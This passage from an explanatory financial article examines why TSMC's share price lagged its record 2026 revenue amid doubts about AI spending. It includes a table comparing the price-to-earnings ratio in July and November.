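TSMC's sales also lag changes in customers' plans. An accelerator takes five or six months to make, and customers commit to much of their supply before production starts. If cloud companies decided in January to buy less, TSMC could still report strong revenue in the spring. Cloud companies' budgets, GPU rental prices and AI companies' revenue from their own customers would give investors an earlier warning.

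### The argument from August to December

AI spending did not slow in 2026, despite fears that it was about to. TSMC reported record revenue and profit for the third quarter, raised its growth forecast again and had its best month ever in October. Nvidia's data-center business was still growing quickly in November. On December 4, Wei was telling customers that TSMC had no extra wafers to sell.

The share price hardly benefited. According to *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026), TSMC closed at NT$2,285 on November 10. That was up 2.2 percent on the day, but NT$5 below the July 17 close and 7.5 percent below the price just before the July results.

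The next table compares the share price with annualized earnings per share, calculated as four times the latest quarter's figure without the Vanguard gain. Both July dates use second-quarter earnings.

| Date | Share price (NT$) | Annualized earnings per share (NT$) | Price divided by earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 2,470 | 100.0 | 24.7 |
| July 17 | 2,290 | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| November 10 | 2,285 | 117.7 | 19.4 |

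In November, investors paid about a fifth less for each dollar of TSMC's profit than they had in mid-July. Doubts about AI spending are a likely reason, though war, interest rates and Chinese competition also worried investors in those months.

A lower price-to-earnings ratio can mean that the shares have become a bargain, or that investors don't expect current profits to last. If a dip in demand cut TSMC's earnings by a third, the November price would be 29 times the reduced earnings, a higher ratio than investors paid in July.
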